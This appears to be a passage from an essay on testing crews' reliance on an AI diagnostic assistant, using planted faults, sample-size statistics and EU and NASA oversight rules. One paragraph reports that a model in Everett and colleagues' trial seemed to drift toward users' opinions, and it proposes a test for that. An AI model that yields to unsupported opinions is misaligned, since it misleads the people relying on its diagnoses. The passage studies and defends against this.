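Questionnaires are cheaper than behavioural tests, and a crew can fill one in after every session. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues write in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* that researchers routinely use trust to judge designs, even though it may not perfectly predict reliance.

A study at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory found no sign that trust predicted reliance (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*). Seventeen Army aviators did four jobs at once on a computer, in four trials of about five minutes each. They could hand any job to automation that was accurate either 70% or 90% of the time. They rated their general tendency to trust automation before the trials and their trust in this system after each one.

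Neither rating predicted how long aviators left the automation on, whether they turned it on themselves, or whether they accepted a prompt to do so. The automation's accuracy did not significantly affect its use either. The kind of task did matter, as aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials but communications in only 25. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a higher workload.

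With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. The aviators also scored better the more they used the automation, so they had good reason to use it whether or not they trusted it. The result shows that a designer can't assume a crew's trust ratings indicate how the crew behaves, but it doesn't overturn Lee's experiments, in which trust and self-confidence together predicted reliance well.

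Different trust questionnaires may not measure the same attitude. The most common one for AI is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Another, by Chancey and others, follows Lee and See's division of trust into performance, process and purpose. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from earlier experiments and found that the two scales were only weakly related. A designer who switched scales between tests could therefore mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the crew's trust.

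Some scales agree more closely. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* reports a correlation of 0.67 between its trust items and the Jian scale, though this still means that each explains less than half of the variation in the other.

Combining a scale's items into one score can also hide information. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) found that the Jian scale measures trust and distrust as separate factors when people rate AI, which fits Visser and colleagues' proposal that someone can have high levels of both. An engineer who trusts the assistant's procedures but is wary of its diagnoses might get the same middling score as one who has no opinion. Questionnaires are most useful for finding out why a crew acted as they did, such as whether they ignored a diagnosis because they doubted it or because they were busy.

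### Should trust be the target at all?

Some researchers object to the goal of calibrated trust as well as to how others measure it. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that calibrated trust suits "small-world" problems, in which people know the options, the possible outcomes and what they want. They think researchers misapply it to "large-world" problems, in which some of these are unknown.

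Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI correctly identifies the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter there, slips in the rain and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust matched the AI's accuracy, but perhaps the hiker should have waited for the fog to clear or turned back. Asking only whether to trust the recommendation leaves out those options. They want AI to help people decide what their goals and options are, and how to choose, before it recommends anything.

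Benk and Sokol also object to Guo and colleagues' method because it assumes that everyone already knows the value of each outcome. They describe the method's limits fairly, but they also accept that calibrated trust is useful for well-defined problems. The low-flow alarm is mostly a well-defined problem, since it has two likely causes, an approved procedure, and a measurement that tells the causes apart.

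The decision isn't entirely well defined, however. The crew might shut down some of the computers to reduce the heat and gain time, and an assistant that answers only "pump A or pump B?" would never suggest this. Designers can require the assistant to list ways to gain time before it recommends anything that is hard to undo. Observers in a simulator could then record whether the crew considered them. Reliance targets are still useful for the diagnosis, but they don't cover the whole decision.

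Another view is that designers should build automation that responds to people, and let trust develop through the interaction, rather than aim for a particular level of trust. They should judge the automation by how well people and machines cooperate and recover from trouble. Unlike the early version of Daphne-AT, an assistant that revises its diagnosis after the engineer reports a reading is responsive in this sense.

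A responsive assistant may also drift towards the user's opinion, as the model in Everett and colleagues' trial seemed to. Designers can test for this by giving the assistant a valid reading that contradicts its diagnosis, which should change its answer, and then an unsupported opinion, which should not. A specification should therefore cover both responsiveness and reliance.

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) raises the moral objection that designing systems for people to trust can obscure the responsibility of the people and institutions behind them. If an engineer follows a wrong diagnosis, people can easily blame the engineer for trusting the assistant too much, even though someone else chose the confidence threshold and decided how to display the answer. Recording who approved each requirement, and on what evidence, would make that responsibility easier to trace.

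### A specification for the pump alarm

The pump alarm targets given at the start described how much the crew should rely on each function. A testable specification also needs a planted fault and a pass mark for each function. A planted fault is an error that testers introduce on purpose, without telling the crew when it will come. The figures here are invented.

| Situation | Required system behaviour | Intended crew response | Planted fault | Pass mark |
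| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-flow alarm | Quote the whole procedure, with its revision date | Measure the motor current before touching pump B | The flow sensor shows half the true flow | 90% of crews measure first |
| Wrong diagnosis | Label it as a lead and name a reading that could refute it | Take the reading and reject the diagnosis | The assistant blames the pump with 95% confidence, but the sensor is broken | 90% of crews reject it |
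| Right but surprising diagnosis | The same | Take the reading and act on the diagnosis | The pump is failing, but the computers are still cool | 80% of crews act within 10 minutes |
| Old data | Show the reading's age, and give no diagnosis if it is over a minute old | Read the gauge on the panel | The data link freezes | The system complies in 99.9% of runs; 90% of crews read the gauge |
| No report on pump A | State that it doesn't monitor pump A's bearing | Inspect the bearing every week | The bearing wears out | 90% of crews find the wear within a week |

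The test includes a correct but surprising diagnosis to catch under-reliance. Without it, a crew could pass by rejecting everything the assistant suggested. The pass marks should depend on how much time and effort a check takes and how much harm each error could do, so where a mistake could kill someone, the pass mark would need to be higher than 90%.

Engineers should test the system's behaviour before they test the crew's. If the assistant presents a diagnosis as a fact instead of a lead to investigate, engineers can learn little from the crew's response about whether the intended design works. Models don't always match their developers' published specifications, so the tests have to use the version that will fly.

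### How many planted faults are enough?

Testers can plant wrong diagnoses, because waiting for errors to occur naturally would take too long. Suppose the assistant is right 98% of the time and the engineer would have been right without it in half of the other cases. Only one case in 100 would then test relative self-reliance, so collecting 29 of them would take about 2,900 cases.

The number of trials needed depends on the maximum failure rate the test allows. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring this probability down to 5%, which is about 3/p trials.

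| Success rate to demonstrate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Software can run 2,995 trials of the frozen data link overnight, but 299 trials with real crews would be very expensive. That is a reason to have the system, rather than the crew, guarantee whatever needs the highest reliability.

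Small tests also fail many good designs. If crews respond correctly 95% of the time, the chance that all 29 crews do so is only 23%, even though the design exceeds the 90% pass mark. Giving that design an 80% chance of passing would take roughly 200 trials, with several failures allowed.

Repeated trials with the same crew are not independent. If each crew faces m planted faults and the correlation between its responses is ρ, then n trials are worth about

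n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, ten faults for each of six crews are worth only about 16 independent trials. Sixty correct responses would then demonstrate a success rate of just over 80%, not the 95% that 60 independent trials would support.

The first planted fault can also change how a crew responds to the next. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who had only received a warning responded differently after missing their first fault. If a ship's first wrong diagnosis could be fatal, testers should count only each crew's first encounter with that kind of fault. Demonstrating a 90% success rate would then take at least 29 crews.

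Few space programmes could find that many astronaut crews. A programme could instead run most of the trials with pilots and engineers, then use a few astronaut crews to look for problems that the others didn't have. Pilots and engineers would still be better substitutes than lay people, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined.

Planted faults should be rare within each session, because a crew that sees an error every ten minutes will watch more closely than one that sees an error every month. Testers can then multiply the share of wrong diagnoses that crews follow by the system's real error rate. If 2% of diagnoses are wrong in service and crews follow 10% of the wrong ones, they will act on a wrong diagnosis about once in every 500 diagnoses. That estimate is too low if crews were more alert in the test than they are in service.

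Planting a fault on a real voyage could endanger the crew, so testers should do it only in a simulator or a clearly separated training mode. The system's accuracy is easier to test in flight. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes letting software choose actions without carrying them out. A ship's assistant could similarly record diagnoses without showing them to the crew, and engineers could compare them with the faults the crew later found.

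A single round of tests isn't enough for a long mission. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for testing trust calibration while people use an AI, argues that calibration needs continuous monitoring because people's perceptions and the AI's trustworthiness both change. On the ship, that could mean planting a fault in a training session every month or two and running a new round of tests after any update to the model.

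### What do current rules ask for?

Current rules and proposals support this kind of testing, but they leave most of the numbers to designers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it, but the article doesn't set a rate at which they must catch errors. A provider could warn operators about automation bias and give them a stop button without finding out whether they notice wrong advice, so a planted-fault test would be much better evidence of effective oversight.

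These duties were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in June. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028. The human-oversight duties haven't changed for stand-alone systems, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the reform is more cosmetic than real and mainly bought the EU time.

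The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in November 2025, covering AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a teammate. NASA's human-system standard, NASA-STD-3001, includes requirements for crew workload and for errors caused by poor interfaces. Designers who already test spacecraft displays with crews to meet these requirements could include wrong advice in the same sessions to test reliance.

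The closest match to the pump specification is a scale that Hobbs and colleagues developed with the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. The scale has nine trust readiness levels and is meant to be used alongside a separate scale for technical maturity.

| Level | Who must find the system's performance acceptable or understandable | Conditions |
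| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Designer | Concept, then task performance |
| 3–4 | Tester | At level 4, several conditions, including some that could cause errors |
| 5–7 | Operator | Simulated, then relevant, then operational environment |
| 8 | Operator | Several conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators | The same |

Separate scales for trust and technological maturity let managers see when trust is higher than the technology justifies. Hobbs and colleagues call high trust in an immature system over-confidence and low trust in a mature one under-confidence. They expect the criteria to need more research.

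Requiring conditions known to cause errors is a strength, because a system can't reach the top two levels by performing well only when everything works. But the levels depend on whether operators accept and understand the system, not on what they do with its advice, so a crew could find the assistant acceptable and still follow its wrong diagnosis of pump B. Level 9 requires universal acceptance, which could penalise a system for having a few sensibly cautious operators. Level 8 would be more convincing for an advisory system if it also required operators to reject planted errors and accept good advice at stated rates.
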